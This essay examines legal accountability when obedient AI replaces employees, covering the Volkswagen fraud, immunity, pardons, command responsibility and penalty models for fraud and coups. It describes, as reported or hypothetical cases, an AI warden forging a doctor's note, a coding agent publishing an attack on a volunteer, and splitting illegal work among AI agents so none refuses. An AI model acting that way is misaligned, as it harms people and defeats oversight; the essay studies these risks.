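Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut nitrogen oxide emissions during them. On the road, the cars polluted far more. The company could afford to pay for the harm, so the case shows what can happen when a company bears the full penalty.

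According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, engineers objected to the software in the fall of 2006, with their supervisors' support. They took the matter to a more senior manager, who decided in November to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

The fraud continued for almost nine years. In August 2015 an employee told California regulators about the software, against supervisors' instructions. Other employees then deleted thousands of documents. American authorities made the fraud public in September.

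Volkswagen has since paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, Euronews (2025) reported. It paid more than $20 billion of that in the United States, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. An American court sent two employees to prison in 2017, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. German courts took much longer to convict anyone.

| Former position | Year of conviction in Germany | Sentence |
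|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of Audi | 2023 | 21 months, suspended, and a fine |
| Head of diesel engine development | 2025 | 4 years and 6 months |
| Head of drive electronics | 2025 | 2 years and 7 months |
| Department head | 2025 | 1 year and 10 months, suspended |
| Board member for development, Volkswagen brand | 2025 | 1 year and 3 months, suspended |

The Audi chief, Rupert Stadler, admitted fraud by negligence and was still the most senior executive convicted when Fortune (2025) reported on the case. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) lists the four sentences from May 2025. All four cases are under appeal.

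The two prison sentences went to managers close to the engineering, while the most senior of the four defendants received the shortest sentence. heise online's *Emissions fraud* reports that the four accused one another and, above all, Martin Winterkorn, the group's former chief executive. They see themselves as scapegoats for failures higher up. The sentences alone don't show whether they are right, because a senior manager may have joined the fraud late or known less about it.

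Winterkorn resigned soon after the scandal broke. Prosecutors allege that he knew about the software by May 2014, which he denies. His trial opened in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident, and the court has provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial.

In one case, prosecutors dropped their investigations of eight of the eleven suspects in return for payments, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports. One was reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American business, who paid €48,500. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, the last large trial began on November 24, 2026, with six defendants and more than 150 hearings planned. The hearings are scheduled to run up to December 2028, which will be 22 years after the engineers objected.

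Volkswagen could also claim damages from its own executives. Fassbach (2025), writing on a blog about directors' insurance, describes the settlement Volkswagen reached with them in 2021. The company had concluded that Winterkorn and Stadler were negligent because they did not immediately investigate signs of illegal software. Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while insurers would contribute about €270 million. The two men would have paid about €1 for every €2,000 that the scandal cost the company.

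More than 99% of the shareholders' votes supported the deal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The deal also waived Volkswagen's claims against all other current and former members of its management and supervisory boards, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2025). In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurers' part because the company had not told them beforehand that the deal freed most other executives from liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025).

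In 2026 Volkswagen put a revised agreement with the insurers to its shareholders, this time for about €278 million, and an investors' association has challenged it. In October 2026 a regional court in Celle also invalidated the approval of Stadler's settlement, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Stadler was to pay €4.1 million towards the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, according to Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

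The €33 billion gave Volkswagen's owners a strong reason to prevent another such fraud. The prospect of such a penalty was much less of a deterrent to a manager in 2006, who could expect to retire before the company paid anything. Some managers did lose their careers and reputations, and two engineers may still go to prison in Germany. But the gap between the company's penalty and its executives' shows why raising corporate fines is an unreliable way to restrain the people who give orders.

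The human engineers objected to the software but carried on with it. AI engineers trained to refuse illegal work could have declined to write it. Obedient ones would have written it without objecting, and would not have defied a supervisor to tell the regulators in California.

### Immunity and the AI warden

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government without its consent. If a state official violates someone's constitutional rights, that person can often sue the official instead, under a federal statute called Section 1983. But qualified immunity protects the official unless the right was clearly established at the time. Suing federal officials is harder still, and the Supreme Court has not allowed a new kind of constitutional damages claim against them since 1980.

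Officials who lose lawsuits seldom pay the damages themselves. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that governments paid 99.98% of the money that people recovered in civil rights suits against the police. Indemnity weakens the deterrent for each officer, but it also helps the victim, because the government has more money than most officers. It also provides a way around sovereign immunity, since a state that no one can sue may still pay a judgment against its employee.

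Replacing the official with an AI closes that route, as *Law-Following AI* shows with its example of a prison warden. The prisoner who lost his eyesight could sue a human warden under Section 1983, and the state would probably pay on the warden's behalf. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner could sue neither the AI nor the state, which is immune. The pharmacist who withheld his medicine would not be liable either, because the warden had forged a note from the prison doctor.

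The example depends on the prison being run by a state. Counties and cities do not have the same immunity, and people can sue them under Section 1983 if an official policy caused the violation. A prisoner in a county jail could argue that the AI's instructions were such a policy. In a state prison, he could try to sue the official who put the AI in charge, but officials are liable under the statute only for their own misconduct, so he would have to show that this official knew of the danger to prisoners and disregarded it. A court could order the state to correct the AI's behavior in future, but that would not restore his sight.

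O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that some immunity doctrines rest on doubtful legal foundations, although the courts firmly accept them. They note that others are part of the constitutional structure. Congress could therefore close some, but not all, of these gaps by giving people a new right to sue.

### Presidents and pardons

The American president has the broadest personal protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private ones. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that a prosecution would not endanger the executive branch's authority and functions. Courts may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official.

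The rule on motives matters most for abuses of power, because an order to audit a taxpayer or deploy troops may look normal apart from the reason for it. The majority argued that presidents who feared prosecution would hesitate to act boldly. The majority also called the dissenters' fears disproportionate, but did not rule on Justice Sotomayor's example of a president who orders commandos to kill a rival.

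Prosecutors could still charge the commandos, but a president can weaken that check by pardoning federal crimes, including military ones, even before trial. After a court-martial sentenced William Calley to life in prison for the My Lai murders, President Nixon had him moved from the stockade to house arrest. An army commander and the Secretary of the Army later reduced his sentence, which led to his parole in 1974.

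A president cannot pardon crimes under state law, and anyone promised a pardon has to trust the president to grant it. A pardon is also a public act that names the person it protects, so voters and Congress can respond. A president served by AI henchmen would not need to promise or issue pardons, because the AI could not be punished.

South Korea has already pardoned a coup leader, Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in 1979. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, an appeal court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and a pardon freed him in December 1997. Yoon Suk Yeol may have remembered this when he declared martial law.

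American pardons have also covered corporate crime. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. The pardon ended prosecutors' effort to obtain about $680 million for investors. Trump also pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million.

### Getting past the private shields

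Making parent companies strictly liable for their subsidiaries would deal directly with the judgment-proof subsidiary. If a parent with assets of 1,000 had to pay for the full harm of 100, it would spend 4 to remove a 10% risk of that harm. Hansmann and Kraakman went further in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposing that shareholders pay for their company's wrongs in proportion to their holdings.

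Critics reply that companies would stop owning the risky business and buy its services from an independent firm with few assets. There is some evidence for this. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. AI would make independent firms cheaper to set up. Parent liability would therefore need to also cover customers who control how a supplier's AI works, much as Diamantis proposed for companies that control and benefit from an algorithm.

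Compulsory insurance would reach independent firms as well. Suppose the company with assets of 10 must insure against the full harm of 100. With a 10% risk, and ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be 10. If the insurer can check that the company has bought the safeguard, which costs 4, it can cut the premium to nearly nothing, and the company saves about 6. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays at 10 whatever the company does, so the company has no reason to buy the safeguard. It is even less careful than it was without insurance, when it risked its own 10.

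The remedy therefore depends on insurers understanding AI well enough to inspect it. Several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they did not yet trust their own estimates. Insurance is also unsuitable for deliberate crimes, because a principal insured against the penalty for fraud would have less reason not to commit it. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance deals better with accidents than with AI systems that commit crimes for their principals.

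German law deals with part of this problem by making directors of listed companies bear some of the loss themselves. If the company insures them, they must pay at least 10% of any damage, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. But directors can buy separate insurance for their share, which largely defeats the purpose.

A clawback takes back pay from executives themselves, so they bear the loss instead of the company. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover any excess bonuses that executives received in the previous three years because of wrong accounts. Executives must repay the money even if they did nothing wrong, and the company may not indemnify them or pay for insurance against the loss.

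The clawback rule would have applied to bonuses based on WorldCom's false profits, but it is a weak deterrent by itself. If a fraud raises an executive's bonus by 4 units and investigators find one fraud in three, the executive expects to repay about 1.3 and keep about 2.7. Unless detection is certain, recovering only the gain leaves fraud profitable on average, so a clawback has to come with a further penalty.

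Critics object that the clawback rule punishes innocent executives and that companies will replace bonuses with fixed salaries, which the rule does not cover. The first objection is weaker when an executive has replaced the accounting department with AI, because the executive chose the system and its instructions and has no dishonest subordinate to blame. The second is harder to answer, although a legislature could extend clawbacks to salaries. The legislature would also have to extend them to wrongs that do not require a company to correct its accounts, since a fraud like Volkswagen's can earn executives large bonuses from sales that really took place.

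## Who answers when a task is split among many people and machines

The Volkswagen managers whom a German court convicted in 2025 blamed one another and their former chief executive. Such disputes are hard to settle in a large organization because dozens of people may each have done a small part of the wrong. If AI replaced most of those people, the person in charge would be easier to identify, but might also find it easier to deny intending anything unlawful.

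### Five employees and one illegal sale

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Criminal law has the same difficulty, because a serious crime usually requires a person who both did something forbidden and had a guilty state of mind.

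Suppose a company sells a machine part to a trading firm, which passes it on to a foreign weapons program in breach of sanctions. Five employees each know one fact:

- A saleswoman knows that the trading firm ordered the part.
- An engineer knows that the part can guide a missile.
- A shipping clerk knows that the trading firm sends everything it buys to a second firm.
- A credit analyst knows who owns the second firm.
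- A lawyer knows that this owner buys for the weapons program.

Anyone who knew all five facts would see that the sale was illegal and might refuse to take part. But none of the employees knows the whole plan, so none sees a reason to refuse, and the sale goes ahead. A prosecutor who later put the facts together would find five people who had done ordinary work without intending to break the law.

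An executive who divided the work on purpose would be guilty, but the employees could not testify to a plan they had never heard of. If nobody had planned the division, there might be no guilty individual.

American courts have sometimes convicted a company by adding together what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. An appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have been more reluctant to establish an intent to defraud this way, and the method does not help convict individuals.

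Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to holding only the organization responsible, because that excuses everyone inside it equally, whatever they did. He thinks investigators accept individuals' excuses too easily. Accepting "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would also clear each replacement, leaving nobody responsible, even though the claim is often true in an organization, as it was at WorldCom, where willing colleagues booked entries that others had refused. Ignorance is no excuse either if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who rewards staff for finishing as fast as possible should expect some of them to neglect safety, even if the executive can't predict who or how.

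These are moral tests, and a criminal court often requires more. Thompson also accepts that the harm may still be greater than everyone's faults combined, even after we blame each person fairly.

### Fewer people and vaguer orders

In the example, a single AI agent could do all five jobs and would then have all five facts. A law-following agent could recognize the illegal sale and decline it, which none of the employees could do. An obedient agent would complete the sale, but its log would contain evidence that investigators would otherwise have to collect from five people. The executive who gave the order would be the obvious suspect.

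The executive could also divide the work again. Splitting it among five employees takes some planning, and they might compare notes, but splitting it among fifty AI agents that cannot read one another's files takes almost no effort. Each agent would see only a part that looks harmless, so even agents designed to follow the law would not refuse. For high-stakes work, regulators could require one law-following agent to have access to all the records and check whether the combined work is legal.

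AI also involves more companies in each task. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to divide the blame among the developer of a model, the company that adapted it, the business that deployed it and the user who gave the instruction, each of whom can say the other three were at fault.

Vague orders are probably a bigger problem. Yao describes a coding agent that published an article attacking a volunteer in February 2026. Its operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, and reportedly did not review the article before it appeared. An executive who wanted a fraud could copy this arrangement, and in the die-rolling experiments people cheated most when they only had to set a goal.

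Suppose a fraud carries ten years in prison and investigators discover one case in three. If the executive ordered the false entries in writing, prosecutors might have an 80% chance of proving intent, and the expected penalty would be about 2.7 years. If the executive only set a profit target, that chance might fall to 20%, and the expected penalty to about eight months. In the second case, using AI would leave the executive as the one obvious suspect, but a court could seldom convict.

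Executives could also give vague orders to human staff, but somebody had to work out what the orders meant. David Schneeman asked for the reasoning behind the WorldCom entry, and a superior who answers such a question creates evidence. An AI could help create similar evidence if it had to explain how it planned to meet a target and get approval before any doubtful step.

### The responsibility gap

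Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. With an ordinary product, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

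A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an expensive meeting. The maker used a sound method but could not have predicted what the elevator would learn, and nobody instructed it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

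Critics reply that people can be responsible without controlling every action. A dog's owner cannot predict each bite, but decides whether to keep the dog and whether to leash it. Somebody likewise decided to install an elevator that learns by trial and error. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. Other critics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but doubt that it matters much, since insurance or strict liability can still compensate the victim.

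Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a missed meeting but a poor one for fraud, because a principal who wants the fraud may treat compensation as a business expense. But Matthias's argument applies less to deliberate wrongdoing. An executive who orders a false entry knows the facts and chooses the result, so there is no gap in responsibility. A gap does open when the executive sets a target, suspects that the AI will have to break the law to meet it, and prefers not to ask, but the executive created that gap and could have avoided it by asking.

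### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an opposite mistake, in which the public blames a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automatic systems, and that neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had also known that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace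 them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

A French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). A lower court had cleared them three years earlier. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reported that the appeal judges found the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The verdict came 17 years after the crash. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, equivalent to a few minutes of its revenue. Both said they would appeal.

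The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear example. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and Uber had switched off the automatic emergency brakes. Prosecutors charged only the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program. Federal investigators considered her inattention the main cause but also criticized Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Uber shared the blame with Vasquez because it had designed her job.

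A company that automated its accounts could create a similar job. Suppose a clerk has to approve 1,000 AI-made entries in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds. The clerk could not check them properly and would rarely refuse one, but would have signed every false entry that went through. The executive could then blame the clerk, and the clerk's right to refuse would give the company almost no protection.

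Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer's software before the accidents became widely known. Good records and an early investigation might protect the clerk in the same way.

### Command responsibility

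Some legal doctrines hold superiors responsible even without proof that they gave an order. The best known comes from the law of war. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had murdered and raped civilians in the Philippines. The prosecution did not have to prove he had ordered the crimes.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute now sets out the requirements. A military commander must have had effective control of the forces that committed the crimes, must have known about the crimes or had reason to know in the circumstances, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or report them for investigation. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard for civilian superiors, showing that the superior knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed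 to them.

American military courts have sometimes required more proof to convict a commander. At the 1971 court-martial of Ernest Medina, William Calley's captain at My Lai, the judge told the jury that it could convict Medina only if he actually knew what his men were doing. The jury acquitted him.

An officer commanding AI soldiers would have trouble using some of the usual defenses. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. A commander who can read an AI's log and switch it off from anywhere has a weaker excuse, at least while communications work. Failed tests before deployment would also help show that the commander should have known.

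The wording of Article 28 is an obstacle because it applies to crimes that forces commit, and an AI cannot commit a crime. Governments could extend it to acts that would be crimes if a soldier did them, but it would still cover only the gravest international crimes, so it would not apply to accounting fraud.

### The responsible corporate officer

For some business crimes, American law goes further and does not require proof that the executive knew or should have known about the violation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs, relabeled them and shipped them to customers. Some were adulterated or mislabeled. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), holding that the offense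 covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 regulators warned him by letter about rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 they found rodents in Baltimore too. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The court said the Philadelphia letter had put him on notice that he could not rely on them. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself with evidence that he was powerless to prevent it.

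Park paid $50 on each of five counts, but the doctrine can lead to prison. After contaminated eggs from an Iowa company made thousands of people ill in 2010, two of its executives, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, each received a three-month sentence. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

This doctrine applies easily to AI because it depends on the officer's authority, not on anyone's intent. An executive who let an AI manage a food warehouse could no more rely on dependable software as a defense than Park could rely on dependable staff, especially after a warning. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects prosecutors to apply the doctrine to executives whose companies use AI.

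Its main limitation is that it covers offenses against public health and safety, such as selling contaminated food, but not fraud. Federal policy has also turned against it. The White House's 2025 executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* states that regulatory crimes without a mental element "are disfavored". According to the National Law Review, the order may weaken enforcement against corporate officers. But the order cannot repeal the food and drug statute, and a later president could withdraw it.

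### Willful blindness

Fraud requires knowledge or intent, but a person who deliberately avoids the truth can count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness, or even recklessness, was not enough. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as knowing that it was infringing a patent.

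In the WorldCom case, Bernard Ebbers said he had not known about the false entries. The judge applied the doctrine, telling jurors that they could convict him if he had consciously avoided learning about the entries, and an appeal court approved the instruction. But the jurors had also heard Scott Sullivan testify that he had told Ebbers about the entries, which was direct evidence of knowledge.

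Willful blindness would work against an executive who set an impossible target and then switched off the log or told the AI never to explain its methods, because those are deliberate steps that leave evidence. It would work less well against one who never opened the log. A court might see that as laziness, and Mukherjee and Chang argue that a general instruction is not by itself evidence of willful blindness. Legislatures could make the doctrine more useful by requiring the AI to report doubtful steps to a named executive, who would then have to ignore or suppress the warning to remain unaware.

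### Duties to supervise

A duty to supervise requires an executive to look for wrongdoing before there is reason to suspect it. In 2023 a Delaware court ruled in a case about McDonald's that a company's officers, like its directors, must make a good-faith effort to oversee the areas they run. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite’s Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) argues that executives face a growing risk of personal liability under such rules. Officers can still meet the standard easily, because a claimant must show bad faith, for example that an officer knowingly ignored warning signs. An executive who bought a reputable monitoring system for the company's AI and read its reports would usually avoid liability.

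American securities law also holds people liable for wrongs committed by those they control, unless they acted in good faith and did not bring about the wrong. But the wrongdoer has to be a person, so if an executive replaces an accountant with an AI, there may be no violation for the executive to answer for. Giving AI legal duties, as *Law-Following AI* proposes, could help close this gap.

A simpler method is to make one person answer for the finished work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers relied on a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Yao notes that the court found they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers, and that they kept defending the decisions after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Because the lawyers were responsible for checking the brief, nobody needed to decide whether ChatGPT had intended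 anything.

Thompson would name the responsible people in advance. He criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for refusing to blame any individual, but he doubts that investigators can always reconstruct who designed a faulty organization over many years. He proposes overseers with a duty to find and correct an organization's defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. British banks already have to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

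A company could name an overseer for each of its AI systems in the same way. Thompson warns that overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but that these aims conflict because people learn most about an organization from friends inside it. AI logs could ease this conflict by letting an outsider see directly what happened. But an overseer who couldn't switch the system off would be in much the same position as the clerk who approves an entry every 29 seconds.

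### Punishing people who did not know

Justice Frank Murphy dissented in the Yamashita and Dotterweich cases. In Yamashita, he pointed out that American forces had destroyed the general's ability to control his troops and then condemned him for failing to control them. In Dotterweich, he objected that "guilt is personal" and that a court should not lightly convict someone who had no evil intention and did not know about the act. He thought that unless Congress clearly said otherwise, an executive who managed a company badly should answer to its shareholders, not to a criminal court.

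The majority in Dotterweich replied that somebody has to bear the hardship. Customers could not test the drugs they bought, while the sellers at least had a chance to learn the rules and the risks. In Park, the court added that executives accept their positions voluntarily and that the law does not demand what is objectively impossible. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that an executive's negligence could be enough to convict, but he dissented because the trial judge had told jurors little more than that Park was guilty if they found him responsible.

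The reply is stronger for an executive who directs AI, because the executive can search an AI's complete log in minutes, or have another system search it, whereas Park could not have inspected every warehouse. The objection has more force when a model behaves in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Punishing the executive would then deter only the use of AI. Holding executives liable only after an earlier warning or a failed test would avoid this unfairness.

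Courts have also found it easier to accept punishment without proof of knowledge because the penalties are light. A first offense like Park's carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. If investigators discovered one fraud in three and prosecutors then convicted the executive 90% of the time, the expected sentence would be less than four months. That might persuade a careless executive to read the logs, but it would do little to deter one who expected to make millions from the fraud. A much longer sentence would deter more, but it would also make Murphy's objection harder to answer, and prosecutors would again need to prove what the executive knew.

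## How large a penalty would replace the lost refusals

The penalty needed to deter a wrong depends partly on how many people could refuse to take part. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the penalty would have to rise if obedient AI replaced most of those people. The model's inputs are guesses, so the comparisons between cases matter more than any single number.

### A model of one wrong

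Suppose a principal is considering a wrong that would bring a gain of G and needs n people to carry it out. Each person refuses with probability r, and one refusal stops the plan. Each person also exposes the plan with probability w, and outsiders such as auditors discover it with probability e. If all these events are independent, the chance of success is

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

and the chance of detection is

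D = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − w)ⁿ

which is 1 minus the chance that outsiders notice nothing and everyone stays silent.

If the penalty is S, the principal expects to gain P·G and lose D·S. The attempt is worthwhile when P·G is greater than D·S, so the penalty must be at least P·G/D to deter it. This assumes that the principal weighs gains and losses rationally, keeps the gain even after getting caught, and can be punished whether or not the attempt succeeds.

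Let r be 5%, w be 2% and e be 20%.

| Who carries out the wrong | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 36% | 47% | 0.77G |
| 2 people and obedient AI | 90% | 23% | 3.9G |
| 2 people and obedient AI, with good records | 90% | 90% | 1.0G |

For a fraud worth $10 million, replacing 18 of the 20 people with obedient AI raises the necessary penalty from $7.7 million to $39 million, because the fraud becomes two and a half times as likely to succeed and half as likely to come to light.

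The last row assumes that good records, such as AI logs that the principal cannot alter, raise e to 90%, which lowers the necessary penalty to about $10 million. Even certain detection would leave it at $9 million, still more than the penalty needed with 20 people, because records do not stop anyone from committing the fraud. But the difference is small enough for a legislature to make up with a heavier fine or a longer sentence.

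The model probably overstates how well human staff prevent wrongdoing. If investigators discovered only one fraud in three, as estimated for large American companies, the penalty needed with 20 people would be 1.1G.

### When success removes the court

An executive who gets away with fraud may still face the courts if an investigator finds the false entry years later, but someone who seizes a government can dismiss the prosecutors and replace the judges. If success brings complete immunity, only a failed attempt can be punished, and an attempt has a positive expected value when P·G is greater than (1 − P)·D·S.

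The necessary penalty is now 1.2G with 20 people and 40G with 2 people and obedient AI. Good records reduce the 40G only to 10G. Replacing the people with AI multiplies the penalty by about 33, compared with 5 for the fraud. Losing the refusals cuts the chance of failure from 64% to 10%, which makes the prize more likely and leaves fewer failures to punish.

Better detection has limited use here because a failed coup is already hard to hide. Even if courts punished every failure, the penalty needed with obedient AI would be 9.3G.

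No court can impose a punishment nine times as bad as holding power is good. For a would-be dictator who finds life in prison exactly as bad as ruling is good, S equals G. Even if every failure led to prison, the attempt would be worth making whenever it was more likely than not to succeed. With a refusal rate of 5%, a plan that needs 14 people has slightly less than an even chance of succeeding, and a plan that needs 13 has slightly more.

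The history of coups in Africa suggests how much the actual penalty for a coup depends on whether it fails. In a 2006 paper, the legal scholars Ku and Nzelibe traced what happened to 785 people involved in coups and alleged plots between 1955 and 2003.

| Event | People | Killed | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed coup | 279 | 35% | 22% |
| Plot announced by the government | 370 | 32% | 24% |
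| Successful coup | 136 | 1% | 0% |

The figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. When participants in the same event met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded the worst one. They also did not count what later happened to the winners, several of whom died violently, including Samuel Doe of Liberia and Thomas Sankara of Burkina Faso.

Of the 201 coups that plotters launched, 89 (44%) succeeded. If 57% of those who failed were killed or imprisoned, an attempt would not have been worth making only if the punishment was at least about 1.4 times as bad as gaining power was good. Many ambitious officers may have thought power was worth that risk.

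Ku and Nzelibe conclude that people who attempt coups discount even extreme dangers, so the threat of an international trial would add little deterrence. They note that the risk of death was no lower in the countries with the most coups. This is weak evidence, because frequent coups may lead governments to punish plotters more harshly. The plotters also may not have been reckless, since they had a fair chance of winning and those who won went free.

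### Amnesties

Winners can also write their immunity into law. In August 2025 Gabon's government granted an amnesty to everyone who took part in the 2023 coup, whose leader, Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema, had since been elected president. The order ends current prosecutions and forbids new ones, but excludes economic crimes and serious human rights violations, according to International IDEA's *Government grants general amnesty to participants in 2019 and 2023 coups* (2025). Thailand has had thirteen successful coups since 1932, and Haberkorn's *Dictatorship on Trial* describes how a series of amnesty laws and court decisions prevented accountability for them. Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld General Zia-ul-Haq's 1977 coup on the ground that necessity can justify otherwise illegal acts.

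Human Rights Watch's *Niger 3 Years of Military Rule Deepens Human Rights Crisis* (2026) reports that Niger's junta still detains the deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, although a United Nations working group has called for his release.

Even plotters whose coup fails may escape punishment. In December 2024 Burkina Faso's government adopted a bill to grant amnesty to people convicted over a failed coup in 2015. To qualify, they would have to admit what they did, behave well and be willing to fight terrorism, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso adopts amnesty law for 2015 putschists* (2024). If plotters expect half of all failures to end in an amnesty, the penalty needed to deter them doubles.

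International law sets some limits on pardons and amnesties. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Open Letter to the President of the Republic of Guinea* (2025) argues that neither can cancel a state's duty to prosecute crimes against humanity. But a coup can succeed without such crimes, and a government can leave the International Criminal Court, which would try them. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, have begun to leave, according to a headline listed in University of Portsmouth's *Update 31 August 2026* (2026).

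### Whether the threat of a later trial deters leaders

Immunity may end when a leader loses power. Let q be the chance that a successful leader later loses this protection. The leader then expects to gain from the attempt when P·G is greater than (1 − P + q·P)·D·S. If q is 10%, the penalty needed with obedient AI falls from 40G to 21G, or from 10G to 5.3G with good records. Even a small chance of a later trial could therefore help deter an attempt, if leaders take it seriously.

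Some evidence suggests that officials do. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (Kim and Sikkink, 2009) studied 100 countries that had been through a political transition, such as the end of a dictatorship or a civil war. It compared each country's yearly repression score with whether the country had prosecuted officials for abuses such as torture and summary execution. In countries that began prosecutions, the score was 0.16 points lower at first and about 0.32 points lower after five years. Twenty years with prosecutions reduced it by 0.78 points in the long run. For comparison, moving from the most authoritarian government to the most democratic one would reduce it by an estimated 1.12 points.

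Prosecutions in neighboring countries helped too. A country that had prosecuted nobody but had at least four neighbors that had held prosecutions did about as well as a country with prosecutions of its own.

Fear of prison cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and Sikkink estimated that truth commissions, which investigate abuses but punish nobody, also reduced repression. Their later paper, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012), linked improvements to the process of prosecution as well as to convictions. A public accusation may damage an official's reputation or change what younger officers consider acceptable.

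The countries in this research had already changed regimes, so their courts could try officials of the old regime. The results are therefore good evidence about officials who expect to answer to a court, but much weaker evidence about someone who plans to take control of the courts. Kim and Sikkink note that officials who have already committed abuses often try to block trials, sometimes by attempting a coup.

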